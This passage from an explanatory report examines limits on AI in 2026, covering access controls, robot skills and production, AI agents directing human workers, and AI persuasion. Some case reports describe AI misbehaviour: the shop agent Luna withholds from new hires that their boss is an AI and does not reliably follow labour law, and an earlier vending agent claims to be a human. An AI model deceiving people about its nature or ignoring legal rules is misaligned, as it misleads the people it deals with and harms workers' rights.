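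In April, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about how widely to share these abilities. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported that OpenAI was offering its less restricted models to vetted officials at every level of US government, while Anthropic argued for tight control. By November their policies looked much more alike. Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes, and OpenAI was offering its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers at first, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

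These restrictions have little effect on most office work. Anthropic said when it released Claude Fable 5 in June that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Programmers may notice the safeguards more than accountants do, because Anthropic later tightened them and warned that they would block some harmless coding and debugging requests.

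Price also limits access, but it has been falling. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### Can people keep control of access?

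One view is that developers, governments and employers can increase or reduce access regardless of what AI is capable of. This view gained some support on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A government can therefore stop people from using a leading model almost immediately, at least when a company runs it on its own servers.

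The same events also showed how imprecise that control can be, because an order about foreigners cut off every American customer as well. The security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He had reviewed an analysis of Fable and found that the model posed no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the software weaknesses that had prompted the concern.

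The opposing view is that competition will keep loosening these restrictions. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, then widened the group to about 200. It released Fable 5 to the public only about two months after introducing Mythos Preview. Help Net Security reports that Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought Anthropic made the public release partly because of competition. He also argued that restricting such a model to 200 organisations barely helps defenders, who need it as much as attackers do.

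The short delay doesn't prove that commercial pressure overrode caution. Anthropic says it waited until its safeguards were strong enough, and more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no general way around them. Both companies were also still restricting their most permissive cyber models in November, even though they could have made more money by selling them more widely.

The evidence suggests that developers can restrict a particular model or feature for months, but keeping a given level of ability restricted for years is much harder. Competitors catch up, and some of them publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't check who is using the model or withdraw it. The newest abilities can therefore remain scarce while last year's become available to nearly everyone.

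Employers have more lasting control over their own systems, because releasing a new model doesn't give it access to a company's bank account. But they are under pressure to give agents more access, since having a person approve every step uses up much of the time the agent saves. OpenAI says its staff have "broad, low-friction access" to agents. By June 2026, it reports, the heaviest users were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, too much for anyone to supervise closely.

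Other companies will probably extend access gradually, starting with actions they can easily undo. The law firm could now let an agent read its bank statements and draft corrections, and could let it post routine entries after it has got them right for several months. The firm would have good reason to keep approving payments itself for longer, because a mistaken transfer can be hard to recover.

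## Can robots bring physical tasks within reach?

To do physical work without a person's help, an AI system has to control a robot. By 2026 the best robots could fold towels or pack boxes for hours with very few mistakes, but they were still unreliable at most household jobs. Robots are also scarce. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so even if robots suddenly became much more skilled, there would be far fewer of them than AI agents for years.

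### From camera images to movements

Most industrial robots repeat a movement that an engineer programmed, such as welding the same joint on thousands of cars. A robot that tidies a bedroom can't work this way, because the clothes are in a different place every day. Many developers of such robots use a vision-language-action model, which uses camera images and an instruction in words to produce movements.

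Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built to clean kitchens and bedrooms. Given the task "clean the kitchen", the model first writes down the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the movements for that step. If ℓ is the task, o is what the robot observes (camera images and the positions of its joints), s is the next step and a is the movement, the model calculates

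P(a, s | o, ℓ) = P(s | o, ℓ) × P(a | o, s).

The last term doesn't include the task, so once the model has chosen to pick up the plate, the robot's movements depend only on that step and on what the robot observes. The model can therefore learn to pick up plates from recordings of many different jobs, including jobs done by other kinds of robot.

Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it to predict the movements in recorded demonstrations. In many of these demonstrations, a person operates the robot by remote control (teleoperation).

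Robots have to react much faster than chatbots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model that sends most of its robots a new command 50 times a second. It plans one second of movement, carries out the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then plans again from new images. A small network refines random numbers into a smooth movement in five steps, because writing out each movement token by token would take too long. The whole model has only about 5 billion weights, compared with a trillion for a large language model such as Kimi K2.6.

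π0.7 also learns from bad attempts, including those of earlier models. Labels tell it how fast each attempt was, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. At work, the robot always gets a prompt asking for quality 5 and no mistakes. Without the labels, the model would tend to imitate a mixture of good and bad attempts. It did worse in every comparison when Ai and colleagues left them out.

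Web data helps a robot more with recognising objects than with handling them. It can teach a model that eggs break, but not how to move a particular gripper to pick one up. When Black and colleagues removed the web data from π0.5's training, the model got much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, but its overall score for tidying rooms hardly changed. Removing the data collected on other robots made it worse at both.

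### Hours of practised work

Robots are most reliable when they do tasks they have been trained on, in places set up for them. In April 2026 the company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that it says succeeds 99% of the time at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Its previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a model without pre-training averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models.

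These are Generalist's own results, on tasks it chose. The company reports that GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row without human help, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a factory that folded 2,000 boxes a day could have 30 failures a day. Generalist says that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% success on every task the company has tried, and that some tasks need higher success rates than the model achieves.

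Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, collected results for other robots. The table combines some of these with Generalist's.

| Robot or model | Task | Amount of work | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Folding boxes | 200 in a row | 99% | 12.1 seconds per box |
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins | More than 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of human speed |
| Figure's humanoid | Sorting packages | One hour | 95% | A quarter of human speed |
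| Physical Intelligence's robots | Folding T-shirts and shorts | not given | 95% | About a fifth of human speed or slower |
| Physical Intelligence's robots | Folding jeans | not given | 75% | A tenth of human speed or slower |

DYNA's robots have also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying customers, who accepted 99% of them. This is better evidence than a demonstration, because the customers could reject bad work. But towels are all much the same shape, unlike the clothes in a family's laundry.

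Robots do worse at tasks that need precision. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on difficult tasks that included unlocking a door with a key. They took about five times as long as a person to use the key. One of Google DeepMind's robots took about four times as long as a person to lace a shoe. Another plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, but Rivière and Denain found no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside the case, where space is tight.

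A robot's slowness often matters less than it seems. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does almost as much as a person working seven hours. A household robot can also fold the laundry while its owner is out.

### Unfamiliar homes and machines

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle for robots is adapting to new objects, places and tasks. Of the 11 industrial and household tasks they assessed in February 2026, they found robots in full commercial use for only one, picking up and moving varied items in a warehouse. Warehouse operators can change their shelves and containers to suit the robot, but a household robot has to work with whatever pans and furniture the family buys.

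The most informative tests therefore take place in homes that were not in the model's training data. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three such homes, with ten trials of each task. The tasks were putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer, and each took about two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Black and colleagues say the robot succeeded consistently, but Rivière and Denain note it often failed on its first try.

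Variety in the training data made a large difference. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on equal amounts of data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well in the test rooms as one trained on data from those rooms. A developer may therefore need data from hundreds of homes, but not from every customer's home, at least for simple tidying.

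π0.7 could also transfer a skill to a different robot. Ai and colleagues had it fold a shirt with a pair of arms that were longer and heavier than most of those in its training data, and for which it had no laundry data at all. It did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms. It also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms.

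Learning to use a new appliance took more help. A person coached π0.7 in words through each step of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers can then use the coach's instructions to train the part of the model that chooses each step, so the robot can do the task alone. This is much more like teaching a new employee than programming an industrial robot, but it works only if the robot can already carry out each step.

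Robotics is also moving so quickly that any list of what robots can't do may soon be outdated. In February, Rivière and Denain found two robots for taking out the rubbish, but neither had removed a bag from an indoor bin. In April, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 could replace the bag in a bin. It had been trained on that task, so the result shows a new skill rather than an ability to improvise. Rivière and Denain had judged cooking to be even further from practical use, because robots had done only parts of it and none had learned new recipes from a few examples.

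### The data gap

Elon Musk and Jensen Huang believe that training on enough data will give humanoid robots the skill to work in factories, serve as butlers or even perform surgery within a few years, according to The Robot Report. The roboticist Ken Goldberg disagrees. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he argues that robots have far too little data to improve as fast as chatbots did. The figure in the title is around how long a person would need to take in the words and images used to train a large vision-language model, according to the abstract of a talk on NYU's website.

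Generalist has one of the largest collections of physical data, with more than 500,000 hours by April 2026. That is about 57 years, so Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is roughly 1,750 times larger. In November 2025 the company was adding about 10,000 hours a week, and at that pace it would need almost 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. But its collection nearly doubled in the five months to April. If it kept doubling that often, it would reach the figure in about four and a half years.

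Robots may not need this much data. A vision-language-action model starts with what its base model learned from the web, and GEN-1 became reliable at several tasks with a tiny fraction of Goldberg's total. But an hour of packing phones teaches a robot little about changing a nappy, so the amount needed to learn nearly every physical task could still be enormous.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* provides a way to estimate the value of more data. After pre-training models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuning them on the same tasks, the company found that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law,

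L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the error, D is the amount of pre-training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. Every doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, for illustration, each doubling would cut it by 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

In Generalist's tests on real robots, more pre-training also raised the success rate, as judged by evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. These tests matter because a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, since one badly timed movement can drop a glass. A model with 1 billion weights soon stopped benefiting from more data, while larger ones kept improving. The company concluded that robotics is "no longer limited by data", which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that more data still helps.

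### Video, simulation and touch

Developers can get more training data without operating robots by hand. Generalist pays people to wear recording devices while they do ordinary tasks, and it pre-trained its GEN-1 model entirely on these recordings. Skild AI trains its models largely in simulation, where a robot can practise thousands of times without breaking anything. Simulation works better for teaching robots to move around than to handle objects, because a small error in the simulated friction of a wet plate can make the real robot drop it.

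Video of people working is far more plentiful, but it leaves out much of what a hand feels. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses friction and touch as reasons that physical work is so hard to learn. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that today's humanoids will become dexterous by learning from video, because human dexterity depends on touch and video doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

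Recent results partly answer Brooks. π0.7 takes in only camera images and joint positions and uses simple two-fingered grippers, yet it can fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso. Cameras can evidently replace touch in more tasks than one might expect. But robots are still slow or unreliable at many of the tasks that are hardest to do by sight alone, where the hand hides the object or a little too much force breaks it. Better touch sensors would help only if developers also collected data from them, since the existing videos don't record touch.

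Robots that already do paid work could supply the data instead. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell, and then training on the data it records. Ambi Robotics, a company he works with, says a package-sorting robot he helped design has sorted more than 100 million packages. If each package took five seconds, that would be about 16 years of experience, though nearly all of it at one task.

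A large fleet could close the gap quickly. About 120,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would record 100,000 years of activity in one year. But customers won't buy that many general-purpose robots until the robots are useful, and the robots may not become useful without the data. Selling robots for narrow jobs first could avoid this problem, but the data will cover only those jobs.

### When an AI model writes the control code

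A language model can also control a robot by writing a program for it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), run in August of that year, tested whether its model Claude could help people do this. The study randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and each team tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

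Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors, because the online instructions were confusing and sometimes wrong. At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't make the connection on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 later did it without help, according to the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team.

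Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but pushed it with too little control to bring it back. People with a handheld controller could see the ball going off course and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.

This was a very small experiment with an easy-to-use robot. The manufacturer's software already handled walking and balance, so Claude never had to work out how to move each leg. The result supports Amodei's point that AI could use existing machines, if the machine already has the necessary physical skill. It is not evidence that a language model can write a program for tying shoelaces. But Anthropic hadn't trained Claude specially for robotics, so general progress in programming can make such machines easier to use.

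### The example of driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long it can take to turn a demonstration into an ordinary service. In 2005, a car built by a team at Stanford University won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert with nobody inside. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after the race. By 2026 driverless taxis were spreading widely, but Rivière and Denain note that the taxis still ran only in limited areas, sometimes with people monitoring them.

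Handling objects takes more precision than driving. A vehicle can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but a robot hand that far off knocks a glass over or misses it. Mistakes in handling can be less serious, though. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian's movement may kill someone. A company can also start using a robot before it is perfect, as Amazon has with its warehouse robot Vulcan, which calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

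Robots doing narrow jobs may therefore reach customers much sooner than driverless cars did. GEN-1 cut the average failure rate from 36% to 1% in five months on the tasks Generalist tested. Robots that cook, care for patients or work around small children are more like driverless cars, because rare mistakes can be serious and developers have to prepare for situations that may come up only once in thousands of hours. The delay for these robots may be shorter than the 15 years for driverless cars, since today's models learn far more quickly than the software of 2005. But even after a good demonstration in 2027, most people might still be unable to use such a robot in 2028.

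### How fast could factories build robots?

Each robot has to be manufactured, whereas software can be copied almost instantly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots were produced in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing. It also considers what factories could produce if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027.

| Kind of robot | Built in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly output by end of 2030 |
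|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | not estimated |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | not estimated |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million |

The growth in humanoids is weak evidence of how useful they are. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, and output is easier to double from a few thousand than from a million. Tesla alone planned to build 5,000 in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. The Chinese company AgiBot finished its 5,000th in December 2025, according to Table.Media's *Humanoid robots* (2026). In *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that Chinese output will roughly double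 at most in 2026, about half as fast as the recent worldwide trend.

The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type a year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so factories could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if they used every one. More complex hands would need more gears and lower that limit. Suppliers can expand, but a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

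Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year is plausible by the end of 2030 if manufacturers expand gear production aggressively and finish several rounds of factories on time. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate assumes that people run the expansion and that robots don't yet help build other robots. Later growth could be much faster if they do.

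Price is less likely to be the main obstacle. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and assumes it falls by 20% each time production doubles. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would lower the cost to about $11,000.

### Far more agents than bodies

If humanoid output keeps quadrupling every year, as the recent trend implies, manufacturers would build about 336,000 humanoids from 2025 through 2027. The AI chips shipped in those years could run 33 to 171 million of the best agents at once, or roughly 100 to 500 agents per humanoid. Including all the robotic arms built in the same period lowers the ratio to 15 to 78 agents per robot, but most of those arms do a single programmed job.

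If those humanoids could do any manual task, and each worked 20 hours a day at today's typical speed of a tenth to a third of a person's, together they would do the work of about 120,000 to 390,000 full-time employees. The agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. So even if robots became as skilled as the agents, AI's capacity for physical work would remain tiny compared with its capacity for computer work.

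More chips would do little to change this. A robot's own model is small, and one large model could plan for several robots, since it doesn't have to control every movement. Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that compute was not a bottleneck for robotic manipulation. The main limits for physical tasks are the robots' skills and the number of robots. A shortage of robots counts as a limit on access, so it is compatible with the claim that compute and access are the main limits, but a lack of skills contradicts that claim.

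The shortage of robots could ease quickly after 2030. About 286 million robots working at human speed for 20 hours a day could match the hours of a billion full-time workers. Building them would take almost 29 years at 10 million a year, but only about five if output doubled every year from that level. Until robots are plentiful, AI systems will usually have to ask people to move or repair things. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that people working under AI direction will come before fully automated robot factories.

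## Can people carry out what AI cannot do itself?

An AI system that can't repair a boiler could hire someone to do it. People already do nearly every kind of physical work, so AI could get that work done through them long before robots are skilled or plentiful enough. In 2026 AI agents ran a shop and a café with staff they had hired. Neither business was making a profit by the autumn, and the staff often had to correct the agents' decisions as well as carry them out.

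How much skill the AI has to supply depends on what the person already knows. An AI system that hires a plumber needs money and a clear description of the problem, but the plumber supplies the skill. If it talks a beginner through the same repair, it has to supply most of the skill. Guiding beginners would do far more to make skilled work plentiful, but there is less evidence that it works.

### Directed workers before robot factories

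In their 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical industry to grow in three stages once AI can do most thinking work. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace those workers and build more robots, and eventually tiny machines would build things with atomic precision. Directing people would come first because it requires better AI but no new machines. Davidson and MacAskill give the same order in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

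In this first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise each one as they worked. It could use the same recordings to find improvements for a whole factory. On a large building project, it could follow hundreds of people at once and change the plan whenever one of them fell behind.

Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold before human limits stopped it from rising further.

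| Source of the gain | Estimated gain | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3-fold | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | Office workers move to manual jobs |

The three gains multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. But the estimate is optimistic. The best worker here is three standard deviations above the average, a level only about one worker in 700 reaches. Part of that worker's advantage may come from strength, dexterity or years of practice, which advice can't replace. Productive firms probably employ productive workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools, vehicles and space. With the low end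 of both ranges and no extra workers, the gain is only about 2.6-fold.

Forethought calls the note rough and allows for some of this. For example, it chose a less extreme figure for firms because AI can't quickly improve their equipment. It also thinks AI might help people work better than anyone does today, which would raise the estimate.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help beginners do skilled physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. None had a human teacher.

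Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people in either group succeeded to rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures they didn't finish.

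A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.6, which includes both no effect and a doubling. Forethought also assumes a doubling for individual workers, but in how much they produce rather than how often they succeed.

Part of the difficulty may be tacit skill, which is hard to put into words. An experienced cook can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner who reads "knead until elastic" may stop too early. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. But tacit skill was less of an obstacle than experts had expected. They thought growing cells would depend heavily on it, yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded in growing them.

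Beginners may also fail to notice when AI is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that skilled workers could benefit more, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask better questions. But skilled workers also have less to learn. The trial included only beginners, so it can't show which effect is larger.

The study is also weak evidence about AI that watches people as they work. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, and those who uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells. Today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, and one that could spot a mistake as it happened might help a lot more.

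### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, and arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), people signed the lease and helped with permits.

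Luna also hired two people to serve in the shop. It advertised the jobs online and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It didn't tell the two at first that their boss would be an AI. It then mistakenly scheduled no one for the opening day, but persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute.

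After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, and its budget had shrunk to a little over $60,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI alone had cost about $20,000. These figures imply total spending of about $60,000, of which five months' rent at $7,500 a month would take $37,500. The rest is too little to pay for the stock and two full-time employees, so Andon Labs may be covering some costs separately, and the true loss is probably larger than these figures suggest.

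Luna's pricing probably contributed to the shop's losses, since it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But a new boutique might also lose money under a human manager, and Andon Labs had no second shop for comparison. The founders wanted to find out which parts of the job an agent would get wrong, and they didn't expect to make money.

Luna, an AI store manager, had to discipline an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it gave only warnings and extra training. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

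A better model didn't fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had warned that they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as no issue.

Luna also can't see the shop well. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop unattended. In Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a clerk says it's "almost like I'm running the store", while the AI has a checklist. So some of what looks like AI running a shop is people using their own judgement.

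### A café without pastries

Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

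By November Mona was running on a newer model, but the café still wasn't profitable. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that after unsold pastries went to waste in the summer, Mona stopped ordering any fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that groups of customers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

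Mona reduced waste to zero without weighing the sales it would lose. Robot arms wouldn't have prevented this failure of judgement. Mona's lack of a body explains very little of the result, because the staff could easily have put pastries on a plate.

These agents may improve. In 2025 an earlier Andon Labs agent ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. It lost money, gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Later that year the companies gave it newer models, better tools and a second agent as its manager. IntuitionLabs reports that loss-making weeks then became rare. A vending machine is much simpler to run than a café, though. Even so, Mona's mistakes are only weak evidence against Forethought's forecast, because it concerns AI that can already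 do most thinking work.

### Agents that post errands

An AI agent that can pay people for single tasks doesn't need permanent staff. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website where agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. People list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job.

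The site attracted many more people than useful jobs. According to Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, it claimed over 70,000 registered workers when about 70 agents were using it, although researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One agent offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office, but the task remained unfinished even though thirty people applied. One reviewer found that the agents mainly wanted people to promote AI start-ups, according to speckx's summary in *RentAHuman Platform Review*.

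Collecting a parcel is easy for a person but harder to arrange remotely. The agent has to choose a reliable applicant, authorise them to collect the parcel and check that it reached the right place. A photograph might prove that somebody has the box, but not that its contents are intact. Delivery companies already solve these problems with tracking, insurance and trained couriers, so an agent may do better to book a courier than to hire a stranger.

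### Who is the employer?

Software can't be sued for unpaid wages, so a person or company has to be responsible for the work an agent orders. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in its shop and guarantees their pay. Another system monitors Luna and alerts the company when Luna breaks its rules. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves looked out for it.

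Responsibility is much less clear on a site for errands. HCAMag's *AI’s latest side hustle* notes that the site presents the employer as software acting on its own instructions. If a worker has an accident while collecting a parcel, the agent's owner, the website and the worker may disagree about who should pay. Companies that want to hire many people through agents will have to settle this first, as Andon Labs did by becoming the employer.

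Workers can also refuse tasks. An electrician may decline to work on a live circuit, whatever an AI agent offers. Such refusals limit what AI can do through people, but they also prevent some of the agent's mistakes from hurting anyone.

### Human speed and human wages

Cheaper computing saves little when most of the cost is people's time. If a plumber charges $120 to replace a tap and an AI agent uses $2 of computing to arrange the visit, free computing would save only $2. AI could save more by diagnosing the fault correctly, so that the plumber brings the right part and doesn't have to come back.

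Directing people isn't always cheap either. Luna's $20,000 bill comes to about $12 per hour of staff work, assuming two people worked full-time for five months. Running several shops with one agent might spread this cost, and AI prices are falling, but the shops would still have to pay their staff.

The agent also has to wait for people. It can draw up a hundred repair plans while a plumber looks for the stopcock, but the plumber will complete only one of them that afternoon.

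Even so, for years people could do far more physical work for AI than robots could. Customers might have 7 to 34 million top agents by the end of 2027. If each agent could direct ten people, they could direct 70 to 340 million workers, compared with perhaps 336,000 humanoid robots. But most of those workers already have jobs, so directing them would add to what the world can do only if it made them more productive or moved them to more useful work.

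### Can AI persuade people to help?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers were mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University. In three of the experiments, each person discussed a political issue by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. AI changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

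The fourth experiment is more relevant to winning cooperation because it measured what people did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised the average by about 7 pence.

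AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. An agent giving a worker spoken instructions can't deliver 294 words in a second, so it would probably lose much of this advantage. It might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, who is more persuasive than most managers.

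Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than unloading a lorry. The participants were also paid volunteers who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers, and caution that AI may not have the same advantage over people the listener already knows and trusts.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months later, AI's influence on political views had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An agent might talk somebody into a small favour today, but the study gives little reason to think that one conversation would keep them working for months without pay.

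Longer working relationships might also make dishonest persuasion less effective. In the experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. But a barista who works for an agent every day has more chances to check what it says.

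## What limits AI besides compute and access?

Compute and access are the main limits on AI for some tasks, but they matter much less for others. Even with plenty of chips and every tool it could use, AI would still have to wait days or weeks for cells to grow, and people would still need time to check results and change how they work. In software, where AI has advanced furthest, developers who adopted the newest tools recorded 180% more changes to their code but released only 30% more versions of their programs.

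### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it runs out of planes. He guessed that five things could similarly limit even a very intelligent system.

| Limit | Example | Would more access remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Biologists wait days or weeks for cells to grow | No |
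| Missing data | Physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between their theories | Only if somebody already has the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity, except in special cases | No |
| Human constraints | A new drug has to go through clinical trials | Partly |
| Physical laws | Chips become unreliable if they hold too many transistors per square centimetre | No, but this is partly a limit on compute |

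Proponents can fairly call some missing data a lack of access. A hospital's records already exist, so an AI system that can't read them needs only permission. But the results of an accelerator experiment don't exist until someone runs it. If the experiment needs a bigger accelerator, AI might persuade governments to pay for one, but people would still need years to build it.

Some human constraints are also limits on access. If only doctors may prescribe a drug, a government could give AI permission to prescribe it too. But a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years if AI ran it.

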